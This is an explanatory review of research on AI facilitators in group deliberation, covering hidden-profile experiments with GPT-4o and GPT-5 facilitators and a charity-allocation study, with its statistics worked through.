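# Can conversational norms for AI systems improve group deliberation?

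## What counts as better deliberation, and what can an AI system do in a group?

Deliberation is the discussion people have before they decide something together. In *Deliberative Democracy*, Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018) define it as communication in which people weigh their preferences, values and interests in a matter that concerns them all. They keep the definition minimal on purpose, so that bad deliberation still counts as deliberation. Juries, hiring panels, citizens' assemblies and three colleagues choosing a hotel in a chat window all deliberate.

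AI systems have begun to join conversations like these. Most of them run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two arrangements that are spreading at work: people bring a private assistant to the meeting, or the organisation puts one assistant in a workspace where everybody reads what it writes. Somebody has to decide how the system behaves, such as whether it should wait until someone addresses it or mention an objection that nobody has raised. These rules are conversational norms, and which of them help a group to reason is an open question.

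### Norms, abilities and platforms

In social science, a norm is roughly a rule or expectation about behaviour that members of a group share; *Cultural Compass* (2026) defines it similarly. A conversational norm for an AI system is narrower and usually written down. It covers what the system says, when, to whom, and what it withholds. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces one set of such instructions, for an agent that receives every message in a group chat. The agent may speak when someone asks it a question, or when it can add something of value or correct important misinformation. It must stay silent when the humans are only bantering or someone has already answered.

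The philosopher H. P. Grice argued in 1975 that conversation works because speakers cooperate. One of his maxims, which *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses in relation to AI, is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. The right amount depends on the purpose of the exchange. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) argue in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* that scientific discussion, democratic debate and creative exchange each have their own ideals, so a rule that suits a brainstorm may be wrong for a jury.

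An experiment on a norm also tests the model's ability to follow it. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 89 people hold 35 typed conversations in small groups. Afterwards the participants wrote messages that an assistant could usefully have contributed and marked where each one belonged. Fifteen language models then tried to place the same messages. When the models could see the whole transcript, 57.8% of the time they chose a turn that at least one participant had called ideal. When they had to decide live, turn by turn, the figure fell to 19.0%, and 46.4% of their placements came before any participant would have welcomed the message. Outsiders who tried the live task managed 23.7%, so it is hard for people too. "Speak when you can help" may therefore be a sound norm and still produce an assistant that interrupts. If an experiment with such an assistant goes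 badly, we can't tell whether the norm, the model or both are at fault, and a better model might reverse the result.

Sites for public discussion also have rules that don't require an AI system to say anything. In *Position*, a paper in favour of AI-supported deliberation, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out that Pol.is and deliberation.io limit how much each user can contribute and switch off direct replies, because replies feed quarrels. Researchers who introduce an AI facilitator and a speaking limit at the same time cannot tell which one helped.

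### Roles, and two kinds of intervention

Professional facilitators disagree about what facilitation is. In *Facilitation in the AI Era*, Beacock and Saltz (2025) interviewed 22 facilitators for Jigsaw, a research unit at Google. Some saw the job as conducting, others as refereeing, and a few did not call themselves facilitators. In this report, a facilitator is a person or AI system that manages a discussion as it happens and leaves the decision to the group. The AI system in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) is a typical example. It takes part in a text chat with three people and decides when to step in.

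A mediator collects each side's view and proposes a position that all might accept. The best-known AI example is the Habermas Machine, which *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses at length. Participants write their opinions, the system drafts a group statement, they criticise it, and the system drafts again. The participants never speak to one another, so there is no live discussion to manage. A summariser condenses what people have said, whether in a chat of twenty messages or a consultation of twenty thousand, without proposing a position.

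Tessler and colleagues also describe a private coach, which helps one person work out a view and put it into words, and an "expert on tap", which answers factual questions. Finally, an AI system can take part with a view of its own. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) call this role debating in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. A devil's advocate is a special case that argues against the emerging choice to test it, whether or not anyone believes the argument.

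Real systems mix these roles. The facilitator that Córdova and colleagues built summarises, prompts quiet members and plays devil's advocate. Because the name of the role is a poor guide to what a group heard, it helps to look at individual messages.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe are choosing between a harbour hotel and a station hotel for a conference. Ana and Ben have praised the harbour hotel's view, price and restaurant, while Chloe has typed nothing for five minutes. The AI system writes: "Chloe, do you know anything about either hotel that hasn't come up yet?" She knows that the harbour hotel's only lift is out of service until the summer, which matters because one of the speakers uses a wheelchair. The system's message was a process intervention, which structures the discussion without adding a judgment on the question. If the system had written "The harbour hotel has no working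 lift, so take the station hotel", that would have been a content intervention, which adds facts, arguments or a recommendation on the question itself.

Long before language models, Miranda and Bostrom (1999), in *Meeting Facilitation*, compared process help with content help in meetings. Process help improved how the meetings ran, judged by participation, relationships and several sorts of conflict, while content help made it worse. That is a reason for caution about content help, but a limited one, because they measured how the meetings ran, and a true and relevant fact can make a meeting less pleasant but lead to a better decision.

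Process help can also steer a group, even when it doesn't address the substance of the decision. Steering is a shift that the AI system causes and the members' own reasons do not. *Facilitator Influence in Group Support Systems* describes a paradox in which whatever influence a facilitator needs in order to facilitate will also change what the group decides. The question to Chloe probably changed the choice of hotel, but it wasn't steering, because it worked through a fact that Chloe knew and the others could weigh. If a system prompted only the members who seemed to prefer the station hotel, it would be steering the group, even though each message would look purely procedural. Summaries carry a similar risk, because somebody or something has to choose what to leave out. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) lists value-laden "neutrality" among the known failings of AI facilitators.

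### How groups go wrong on their own

In the classic demonstration, *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), students in groups of four chose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. When every member read the full profiles, 83% of the groups chose A.

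Other groups received the same facts, but divided unevenly among their members. Each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones, and no two members had the same two. Together, the members still had all the facts, and the instructions warned them that others might know things they did not. Only 18% of these groups chose A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile task, in which the group can identify the best option only if members share what they privately know. Researchers now also use such tasks to test AI facilitators.

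A fact that more members know is more likely to come up, partly because each of them might mention it. If each member mentions any fact they know with probability *p*, independently of the others, then a fact known to *n* members comes up with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 0.3, a figure invented for illustration, a fact known to one member of a four-person group would have a 30% chance of coming up, and a fact known to all four would have a 76% chance. Preferences make the imbalance worse, because people recall and report facts that favour the option they already like. Stasser and Titus attribute some of this to a social expectation that members will argue for their favourite, which is a conversational norm that nobody designed.

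Groups also settle early. Across all conditions of the experiment, 47 groups began with one candidate ahead, and 43 of them chose that candidate. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help, so they gave members of some groups facts that would split them between B and C. Those groups chose A no more often than the rest, which suggests that disagreement over two inferior options does not by itself bring out the facts about a better one.

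Bächtiger and colleagues, summarising research on juries, report that class, race and gender still affect how much people take part, though less than they did. *Deliberative Distortions?* uses "domination" to mean a slightly different problem, in which everyone's opinions drift towards those of the better-off, better-educated or male members. An AI system that evens out speaking time could still leave this drift unchanged.

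A group whose members agree from the start has another problem. Sunstein (1999) reports in *The Law of Group Polarization* that after discussion, groups tend to move further in the direction they were already leaning. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* gives rough figures for a scale from zero to eight, on which a group that starts with a median of six will usually end at seven, and one that starts at three will usually end at two. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, ran one discussion exercise among liberals and another among conservatives. In each exercise, participants' views became more extreme and more alike. This held even for opinions they stated anonymously, so a wish to please the others in the room cannot be the whole explanation.

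One account, which Stasser and Titus take from the psychologists Burnstein and Vinokur, is that members of a like-minded group know different arguments for the same side. When they share these arguments honestly, everyone gains new reasons to take a more extreme position. If that is right, designers of AI facilitators have a problem, because prompting members to share what they privately know is what a group with a hidden profile needs, but it could make a like-minded group more extreme.

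### What can improve, and what can get worse

Where a task has a right answer, researchers can count how many groups find it. This is the cleanest measure, but also the rarest outside the laboratory. The amount of information that members share is nearly as clean a measure, provided researchers count the information that members held privately before the discussion. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts that everybody already knew, but only the amount of privately held information that came up affected the quality of the decision, and even a long discussion may contain very little of it.

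Most political questions have no correct answer to check against, so researchers assess whether people give reasons, respond to one another and show respect. One way to measure this is the Discourse Quality Index, which scores contributions to a debate. What should count as a reason is contested. Bächtiger and colleagues describe how theorists have come to accept testimony and storytelling alongside formal argument, partly because accepting only formal argument favours people with more education.

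Software can measure equality of participation by counting words, but equal word counts are at best a rough stand-in for what theorists now ask for, which is an equal opportunity to influence. They moved away from asking for equal influence because they think a good argument ought to move people more than a bad one. Representation of minorities is a separate criterion. It concerns whether a view that few members hold survives into the decision, the summary or the group statement, which may not happen even if the minority talks a great deal.

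That leaves agreement and satisfaction, which are easy to measure and easy to mistake for success. In the hotel example, if nobody prompts Chloe, she goes along with the others, and the vote is three to none for a hotel that one of the speakers cannot use. If she mentions the lift, Ana might change her mind while Ben does not, and the vote is two to one for the station hotel. The decision is better, although agreement has fallen and Ben is annoyed. Something similar happened in real groups in 1985. When Stasser and Titus distributed the facts in a way that made candidate B look better, 61% of members preferred B before discussion and 75% did afterwards, while support for the stronger candidate fell from 25% to 20%.

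Agreement matters when a group has to act. But Beacock and Saltz note that many structured conversations need no decision, because their purpose is to gather ideas or change how participants see one another. Bächtiger and colleagues add that deliberation can succeed just by clarifying what the conflict is about.

Satisfaction is also an unreliable measure of better deliberation. In Miranda and Bostrom's study, better-run meetings left people much more satisfied but did not improve the quality of what the groups produced. Enríquez and colleagues warn that people may prefer validation to challenge, so a system built to please its users could harm the discussion. Even outcomes that seem to go together can move in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues let junior members of a group send dissenting views to an AI system, which reworded them and posted them as its own, and the junior members participated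 more but felt less safe.

### How to read the experiments

A good experiment assigns the AI system to groups at random, because groups that choose a facilitator for themselves may be more careful to begin with. Many researchers also preregister their hypothesis and planned analysis, which means filing them before seeing the data. This makes it harder to measure twenty things and report only the one that came out well. Córdova and colleagues randomly assigned groups to conditions and preregistered their prediction that facilitated groups would share more.

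An effect size measures how large a difference is. In one experiment, 15 of 46 groups without a facilitator chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 groups with an AI facilitator that addressed the whole group. The odds of success were 15 to 31 without the facilitator and 26 to 20 with it. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 2.69, where 1 would mean no difference. For ratings and other averages, researchers often use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If ratings have a standard deviation of two points, a gain of one point is a *d* of 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

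A confidence interval shows how precisely an experiment has estimated an effect. If researchers ran the same experiment many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The odds ratio of 2.69 has an interval from 1.15 to 6.28. This excludes 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but it is consistent with anything from a slight benefit to a very large one. The experiment had 414 participants, but people who have just talked one another into a choice do not give independent answers, so the comparison is based on 46 group decisions in each condition.

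## Can an AI facilitator help a group pool what its members know?

A hidden profile task should be easy for a facilitator to help with, because the group already holds every fact it needs. Even a facilitator that knows nothing about the question can help by getting people to say what they know. Two large experiments have tested language models as facilitators in these tasks, with conflicting results. In one, the model brought out more facts, but the groups chose no better. In the other, the share of groups that decided correctly rose from about a third to more than half.

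### A city that looks best to everybody

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked groups of five strangers to choose which of three invented cities, Eldoron, Myloria and Cragnio, should host a sporting event much like the Olympics. There were ten facts about each city, each of them good (such as friendly residents), bad (such as high humidity) or neutral (such as a reputation for biotech). A survey beforehand had confirmed that people saw the facts this way. If every good fact scores 1, every bad fact −1 and every neutral fact 0, Eldoron wins easily.

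No member could see that. Some facts went to everybody, some to several members and some to only one, and the researchers dealt them out so that Myloria came first on every sheet. Participants went by the names of colours:

| Facts counted | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 facts | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue's sheet | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Orange's sheet | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Green's, Pink's and Red's sheets | 1 | 3 | 2 |

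Myloria is a decoy, and all five members will vote for it if they read their sheets carefully and vote honestly. Averaging their opinions is even worse, because it puts Eldoron, the right city, last with 1.4 points, behind Myloria with 3 and Cragnio with 1.8. The members will choose Eldoron only if the facts they exchange persuade them to abandon the choice they all started with.

The 281 groups each had ten minutes in a text chat and were randomly assigned to one of four conditions. Seventy groups had no help, 71 saw a single message at the start saying that people might have different information and should share it, 70 had a sixth participant who acted as facilitator, and 70 had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, in that role. The human and the model received the same core instructions, which were to make sure that everyone was heard and shared what they knew, then keep a tally of the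 pros and cons. Neither had any information about the cities. The model sent the group a message every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

### More facts, same decisions

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the thirty facts than groups without help (Cohen's *d* = 0.61). They also mentioned more than groups with a human facilitator or a one-time message, neither of which did significantly better than groups without help. Members of the GPT-4o groups sent about as many messages as those in other groups but included more facts in each, without making the discussions longer.

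Much of the gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have contributed nothing. In 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, every member added at least one new fact, compared with 39% of the groups without help. The most forthcoming member of each group added no more than usual. A likely reason is that GPT-4o called on people by name. It did so in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, nearly a quarter of whom never did.

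The human facilitators were ordinary online participants with no training, so the result doesn't show that the model would outperform professionals. Their messages averaged nine words, compared with 79 for the model. The result does suggest that asking an untrained colleague to "make sure everyone is heard" may achieve very little.

The extra facts did not lead to better choices. Eldoron won in 23% of the groups with GPT-4o, 31% of those without help, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 21% of those that saw the message. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. The first two percentages represent 16 and 22 groups out of 70, an odds ratio of 0.65 with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 1.37. GPT-4o may therefore have done some harm or a little good, but a large benefit is unlikely.

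Alsobay and colleagues then worked out which city each group would have chosen if it had counted the facts that came up in its own chat. Eldoron would have won in 63% of the groups with GPT-4o and in 60% of the groups without help. Many groups had shared enough facts to favor Eldoron but picked another city. Lack of information wasn't their main problem, so a facilitator that only drew out more of it could do little to improve their choices.

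The groups also weighed the facts unevenly. Each extra point for Eldoron, the best city, in the chat was associated with 48% higher odds of choosing it over Myloria, the decoy, while each extra point for Myloria was associated with 52% lower odds. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, a point for Myloria weighed 1.86 times as much as a point for Eldoron. These are correlations, so they don't show how people reasoned, but they fit a familiar pattern in which people pick a favourite from their own sheet and then let it colour how they judge whatever they hear. Alsobay and colleagues cite Alan Dennis's earlier conclusion that giving a group information doesn't ensure that the group will think about it.

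The participants noticed none of this. In all four conditions they thought they had done the task well, and 254 of the 281 groups reported a unanimous decision. They rated GPT-4o better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information, but also more distracting. An organisation that evaluated the facilitator by a satisfaction survey and a count of who spoke would have judged it a success.

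### Getting quiet people to speak

GPT-4o's success with quiet members fits other evidence, most of which is about participation rather than decisions. The largest body of data comes from a Stanford platform for video discussions without a human moderator. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) explain in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that the platform sends private invitations to speak, some of which mention the argument the group has discussed least.

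*Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of these nudges. A nudge is due when someone has not asked to speak for three minutes, but the software skips some at random. People asked to speak within 30 seconds after 10.4% of the 27,899 nudges, compared with 6.4% of the 5,222 occasions when the software skipped one. That is a relative increase of 65%, but it still takes about 25 nudges to produce one extra request. The first nudge worked best, with a response of around 15%. By the fourth, people were no more likely to ask to speak than if the software had skipped the nudge.

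To check whether people who speak only because a machine has prompted them have little to say, the researchers had GPT-4 rate contributions for supporting examples, new ideas, links to earlier remarks and value for the discussion that followed. Contributions after a nudge scored about the same as those after a skipped one. Among 607 people who had spoken both with and without a nudge, the average difference was close to zero. This is encouraging for the norm, with two reservations. First, a 30-second window cannot distinguish someone who would never have spoken from someone who would have spoken a minute later. Second, a high rating for novelty does not mean that the speaker revealed a fact nobody else had, which is what solving a hidden profile requires.

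The wording and audience of a nudge also matter. In *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, Do, Kong and colleagues (2022) asked 42 small groups to write a slogan for a charity bake sale. In most conditions, a chatbot identified the member who had contributed least and tried to draw that person in, repeating this every six minutes. The researchers measured inequality of participation with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person does everything. The coefficient was 0.11 when the bot wrote privately to the quiet member by name, 0.19 when it named that person in front of the group, and 0.15 when the group heard only a general remark about the value of balanced participation. Naming someone publicly may therefore have been worse than naming nobody.

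Participants described the public call-outs as embarrassing, and some said a person might answer once and then withdraw. Several people in the city experiment felt the same about GPT-4o, and one complained that it "singled me out". A public appeal to everyone avoided this and balanced participation about as well as the private message did (0.10). Do and colleagues also tried having the bot ask the most active member to bring in the quiet one. People found this less embarrassing than a public call-out, but some of the active members ignored the request. All these figures are rough because each condition had only seven groups.

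No strategy improved the slogans. Raters gave the highest average marks to the groups that had heard only the general remark, although the differences were not significant. A bot can also mistakenly urge someone to contribute who is already doing so. *To Err is AI* (2023) reports that a message repairing the mistake improved these people's experience of the discussion.

### A facilitator that raised the number of correct decisions

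The more encouraging experiment is the one by Córdova and colleagues, in which 138 groups of three strangers chose the best of three candidates for a professorship. The candidates had ratings of average, good or exceptional on ten criteria. Participants learned the rule in advance: the best candidate is the one with the most exceptional ratings. Everybody saw four of the criteria, and each member privately saw two more. Counting exceptional ratings gives this picture:

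| Ratings counted | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten criteria | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| First member's sheet | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second member's sheet | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third member's sheet | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Here the members start with three different favourites, and one of them is already right.

A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, each member had an AI facilitator whose messages only that member saw, and in the rest a shared one wrote to the whole group. Both kinds could summarise, nudge a quiet member or play devil's advocate. The software checked the chat every ten seconds. When it found a new message, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored how helpful each of the three interventions would be at that moment, from 0 to 100. For example, rapid agreement without objections raised the score for a devil's advocate message, and a recent nudge lowered the score for another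 one. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that message. Otherwise the facilitator sent nothing. If somebody had typed something while GPT-5 was writing, the software discarded the message and began again.

GPT-5 was not given the candidates' ratings, but its instructions listed the criteria that members had private information about. The shared facilitator's instructions, for instance, identified which member had information about mentorship and teaching. The facilitator could therefore direct each question to the member who had the relevant information, which GPT-4o could not do in the city experiment. A facilitator in a real meeting would have this advantage only if someone told it who was responsible for what.

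Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups decided correctly. With one, 52 of 92 did, 26 in each of the two facilitator conditions. Pooling those conditions leaves the odds ratio at 2.69 (52/40 divided by 15/31) but makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is the square root of 1/52 + 1/40 + 1/15 + 1/31, or 0.378, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 5.64. The 1/15 term, from the 15 correct groups without a facilitator, makes up almost half of that sum, so more unfacilitated groups would have improved the precision most.

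The researchers also excluded 48 groups under rules they had set in advance, mostly because a member never cast a final vote. These exclusions would still distort the comparison if the facilitator affected who stayed to the end.

### Correct, wrong and split

In this experiment, a group's decision counted as correct only if all three members voted for candidate A, and members knew that they would earn a bonus only if this happened. Two votes for A and one for B counted as a failure, just like three votes for B. A facilitator could therefore raise the score either by leading groups to the right candidate or by getting groups that already leaned towards A to vote unanimously.

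Facilitated groups certainly closed ranks. They sent nearly 60% more messages that expressed agreement with a choice, and they were much more likely to vote unanimously. Córdova and colleagues report the latter as odds ratios, 4.11 for private messages and 4.75 for group messages. With 46 groups in each condition, only one set of whole numbers fits both: 23 unanimous groups without a facilitator, 37 with private messages and 38 with group messages. Subtracting the correct decisions shows how often the groups were unanimously wrong:

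| Final vote (46 groups each) | No facilitator | Private messages | Group messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for a wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Unanimous mistakes thus rose from 17% of groups without a facilitator to 25% with one. The numbers are too small to rule out chance, but an increase would matter because members of a split group at least know that something is unresolved. Among the groups that did agree, the share that chose the right candidate hardly changed, from 65% without a facilitator to 69% with one. Most of the measured benefit came from the drop in split groups (bottom row), from half of the unfacilitated groups to fewer than a fifth of the facilitated ones.

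The facilitator's advantage under a majority count depends on how the split groups voted, which the published figures don't show. If most of the 23 split groups without a facilitator had a two-to-one majority for A, the advantage would shrink greatly. It could even disappear, since up to 38 of the 46 unfacilitated groups (83%) could have had a majority for A, compared with at most 69 of the 92 facilitated ones (75%). If the split groups mostly leaned towards B or C, the advantage is real whether we count majorities or unanimous decisions. The facilitator was not pushing groups into agreement at random, though, since per 46 groups it added 11 unanimous decisions for the right candidate and only three or four for a wrong one.

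In the supplement to their paper, Córdova and colleagues counted how many members of each group had good grounds to vote for A, meaning that A was ahead when the information on their own sheet was combined with everything specifically mentioned in the chat. In the condition with group messages, the 11 additional correct decisions came mostly from groups in which two or three members had such grounds, as we would expect if members were pooling what they knew. With private messages, 9 of the 11 additional correct decisions came from groups in which no more than one member had such grounds.

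Those groups reached the right answer without sharing all the facts that supported it. Perhaps one member said "A has the most exceptionals" and the others took it on trust, or perhaps, as the researchers suggest, the private facilitators repeated facts that their users would otherwise have discounted. Trusting another member's tally works well enough among honest strangers, but it would work less well if somebody had miscounted or had an interest in the outcome. The subgroups are small, and the researchers call this part of their evidence exploratory.

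### Private messages or messages to everyone

Groups were equally accurate with both kinds of facilitation, but each kind appeared to change the discussion differently. Groups without a facilitator disclosed on average 1.7 of the six privately held ratings for candidate A, the best candidate. Those with private messages disclosed 1.9, and those with group messages 2.3. Only the groups with group messages disclosed significantly more than unfacilitated groups, and even they left most of the private information about candidate A unsaid. After adjusting for how much they talked, groups with private messages repeated commonly known facts roughly half as often as unfacilitated groups did. The two facilitated conditions did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so it is too early to conclude that shared facilitators bring out facts while private ones cut repetition.

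Users had a clearer preference. They rated the shared facilitator higher on all eight questions about it, and the difference was significant on seven. The largest difference was in how much they felt they were collaborating with it (*d* = 0.44). People with private facilitators disliked that everyone was getting different messages, and one wished that the messages were "universal info between all participants". Participants' ratings of the discussion itself and of how hard they had worked were similar across the three conditions.

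This seems to contradict the slogan experiment, where people found private messages less embarrassing, but the bot in that experiment only nudged people. The private facilitators in the hiring task also gave summaries and counterarguments, and a summary that only one person can see is of limited use to a group trying to agree on what it knows. A sensible norm might be to nudge in private and summarise in public. This suggestion rests on comparing two experiments with different tasks, software and participants, and nobody has tested the combination against the alternatives.

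### Why did one facilitator help and the other not?

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies' results. Their odds ratios, 0.65 and 2.69, are far apart, and the intervals overlap only between 1.28 and 1.37. But no experiment has isolated the cause, and the studies differ in almost every respect that could matter.

One difference is the scoring, which alone might account for a good part of the contrast. Alsobay and colleagues treated the city reported by a majority of members as the group's decision, and 90% of their groups were unanimous anyway. A facilitator that mainly helped groups agree would have had almost no room to help. In the hiring task, it would have had plenty, because half of the unfacilitated groups were split.

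The starting positions also differed, and older research suggests that this can matter. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) describes an earlier experiment with three members per group and three options, the same structure as the hiring task. Half of the groups found the best option when each member began with a different favourite, but none did when all three began with the same wrong one. When three members each favour a different one of three options, somebody always favours the right one, so the result could reflect either the disagreement or the presence of an advocate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues separated the two by giving 135 groups a fourth option. Disagreement helped even when everybody's favourite was wrong, and it helped more when somebody favoured the right option. Stasser and Titus had seen no such benefit, but in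 their experiment the facts had only partly produced the intended split in preferences.

GPT-4o faced the harder case in the city task, where all five people had the same wrong favourite. A quiet member who speaks up in such a group may well add another point for Myloria. In the hiring task, one member in three had a reason to argue for A from the beginning, and a facilitator only had to make sure the others listened. Córdova and colleagues name a shared wrong favourite as a harder test for future work.

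Participants in the GPT-5 study also had an explicit rule for deciding, and the facilitator's summaries fitted it closely, since GPT-5 was instructed to list how many exceptional ratings each candidate had so far. Once members had shared their facts, they only had to find the highest number. GPT-4o also kept a tally of pros and cons, but nobody had told its participants to count each fact equally, so they still had to decide how much humidity mattered compared with friendly residents. If this explains the different results, designers should have a group settle how it will decide before anyone asks for more facts.

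A clear rule isn't enough by itself, though. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes describe groups that worked with explicit ratings and earned money for finding the best candidate, but still found that candidate less often than they would have by guessing. Those groups had no AI system to keep a tally, so a rule may work when combined with a running count.

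The devil's advocate may also explain the improvement, since only the hiring experiment had one. Its messages reached 56% of participants in the private condition and 76% in the group condition. Its instructions were to pick a rival to the emerging choice and give strong reasons for it, which is a content intervention, although Córdova and colleagues present their facilitator as working on the process. In a group that was settling on B, the rival was either C or the right answer. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports better decisions under devil's advocacy in human groups, but also more personal friction, and suggests that the benefit may shrink when the profile is more deeply hidden. The nudges are less likely to explain the improvement. They reached 22% of participants with private facilitators and 59% of those with a shared one, yet accuracy was the same in both conditions, and members'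 shares of the talking were similar in all three.

The difference in results is probably not all due to GPT-5 being more capable than GPT-4o (neither model is current any more). GPT-4o did get people to share what they knew, as it was meant to. The failure came afterwards, when the members weighed the facts, and a stronger model with the same instructions would have faced the same five people with the same favourite. Timing could matter more. GPT-4o posted about seven long messages in ten minutes whether or not anyone needed them, and some participants felt rushed. Separate experiments have examined how often a facilitator should speak. Group size may also matter, since people in a group of five each have less time to explain what they know and more colleagues to persuade. The amount of information probably doesn't explain the difference, because both tasks contained thirty pieces.

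Swapping the facilitators between tasks would narrow down the explanation. Alsobay and colleagues have published their data and software, so another team could test the GPT-5 facilitator on the city task and the GPT-4o facilitator on the hiring task, and score both tasks by majority and by unanimity. If the GPT-5 facilitator leads groups to Eldoron, its design explains the difference. If both facilitators help with the hiring task and neither helps with the city task, the task explains it, and AI facilitators of either kind are least useful to the groups that most need one because their members all start out agreeing on the wrong answer.

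## Does a facilitator help when there is no right answer, and how much should it say?

Groups in the hidden profile experiments could have found the right answer by counting. Most committees can't check their decisions that way, and Córdova and colleagues leave open whether a facilitator helps a group that has no decisive fact to bring out. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, by Aaron Parisi and four colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested this with real money. The facilitators had little effect on agreement and did not even out participation, but participants liked them. One charity ended up with a smaller share of the money.

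### Dividing $7,200 among nine charities

The experiment had 879 participants, counting a few people who took part twice. In groups of three, they decided how to split $7,200 among nine charities, whose causes ranged from rainforests to eye care in India. Each group held three rounds, with three different charities in each. In each round, the members privately divided a budget by percentage, discussed it by text chat for up to five minutes, and then privately divided it again. The average of their final answers was the group's decision. Groups whose members gave more similar final answers had more influence on the real payout, and everyone knew this.

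The first study, with 204 people, compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as facilitators. All three had the same brief instruction to help the group explore its options and agree on exact percentages. The second study, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared having no facilitator with having Gemini follow either of two sets of instructions. Under the first set, Gemini summarised the discussion. It could restate views, point out tensions and suggest next steps, but not propose percentages. The second set, which the researchers call principles-based, listed six ways in which discussions go wrong, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and gave a remedy for each. Gemini was supposed to stay silent unless it noticed one of these problems. Every group tried all three conditions of its study, in random order.

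The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ. *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between members' percentages for the same charity. *D*ₑ is the average squared difference among all nine of the group's percentages, ignoring which charity each belongs to. They then rescaled alpha so that identical answers score 100, randomly shuffled ones score about 25, and nothing scores below 0.

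Two of the published chats show what the scores mean. In one, the members opened with 60%, 45% and 40% for a women's charity and between 20% and 30% for each of the other two charities, which gives a score of 75. In the other, one member favoured oceans, another rainforests and the third orphans, and their percentages score 2. However, people who nearly agree can also get a low score. Three people who answer 35/33/32, 32/35/33 and 33/32/35 never differ by more than three points, but they score 0 because their favourites differ and there is hardly any overall spread. The researchers also calculated simpler measures of distance, which gave similar averages with and without a facilitator.

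### Agreement hardly changed

These are the average scores in the second study:

| Condition | Before discussion | After discussion | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 51.8 | 80.7 | 28.9 |
| Summarising facilitator | 50.4 | 82.2 | 31.8 |
| Principles-based facilitator | 51.1 | 77.5 | 26.4 |

Neither facilitator made a significant difference. Going by the published standard errors, the summarising facilitator's effect on the rise was probably between −3 and +9 points, and the principles-based facilitator's was probably between −8 and +3. On average, groups with the principles-based facilitator did slightly worse than groups with none, although Parisi and colleagues describe the effects of facilitation as consistently positive. In the first study, scores rose by 26 points with Gemini, 28 with Haiku and 17 with GPT-5 mini. Those differences were not significant either, and that study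 had no unfacilitated groups for comparison.

Facilitators had little room to increase agreement. Members started about halfway up the scale, but at least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in perfect agreement. Everyone had the same information about the charities and a reason to compromise. A group with a real conflict of interest might need more help, but we can't tell from this experiment whether a facilitator would provide it.

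It also can't show whether any group gave its money away wisely. The only evidence on the quality of argument is a count of words such as "because", "think" and "so". Participants averaged 2.8 of these words each without a facilitator, 2.8 with the summarising one and 2.7 with the principles-based one. The measure is crude, but the principles-based facilitator's records suggest why reasoning might not have improved. The facilitator diagnosed agreement without reasons 636 times. One of its norms should have led it to test early agreement, but it chose to check that everybody agreed in 525 of those cases and to ask for a reason in only 63.

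Asking for reasons also has a drawback, at least when time is short. In the group that opened with a score of 75, the facilitator asked what had influenced people's figures and then twice invited them to respond to one another. The members agreed that the women's charity should come first, but the five minutes ran out before anyone proposed a common split.

### How a neutral message can move money

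Groups with the principles-based facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups without a facilitator did, and groups with the summarising one gave it 3.8 points less. Neither facilitator was supposed to favour any charity. After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators shifted the allocations by restating members' proposals, including ones far from what the others wanted.

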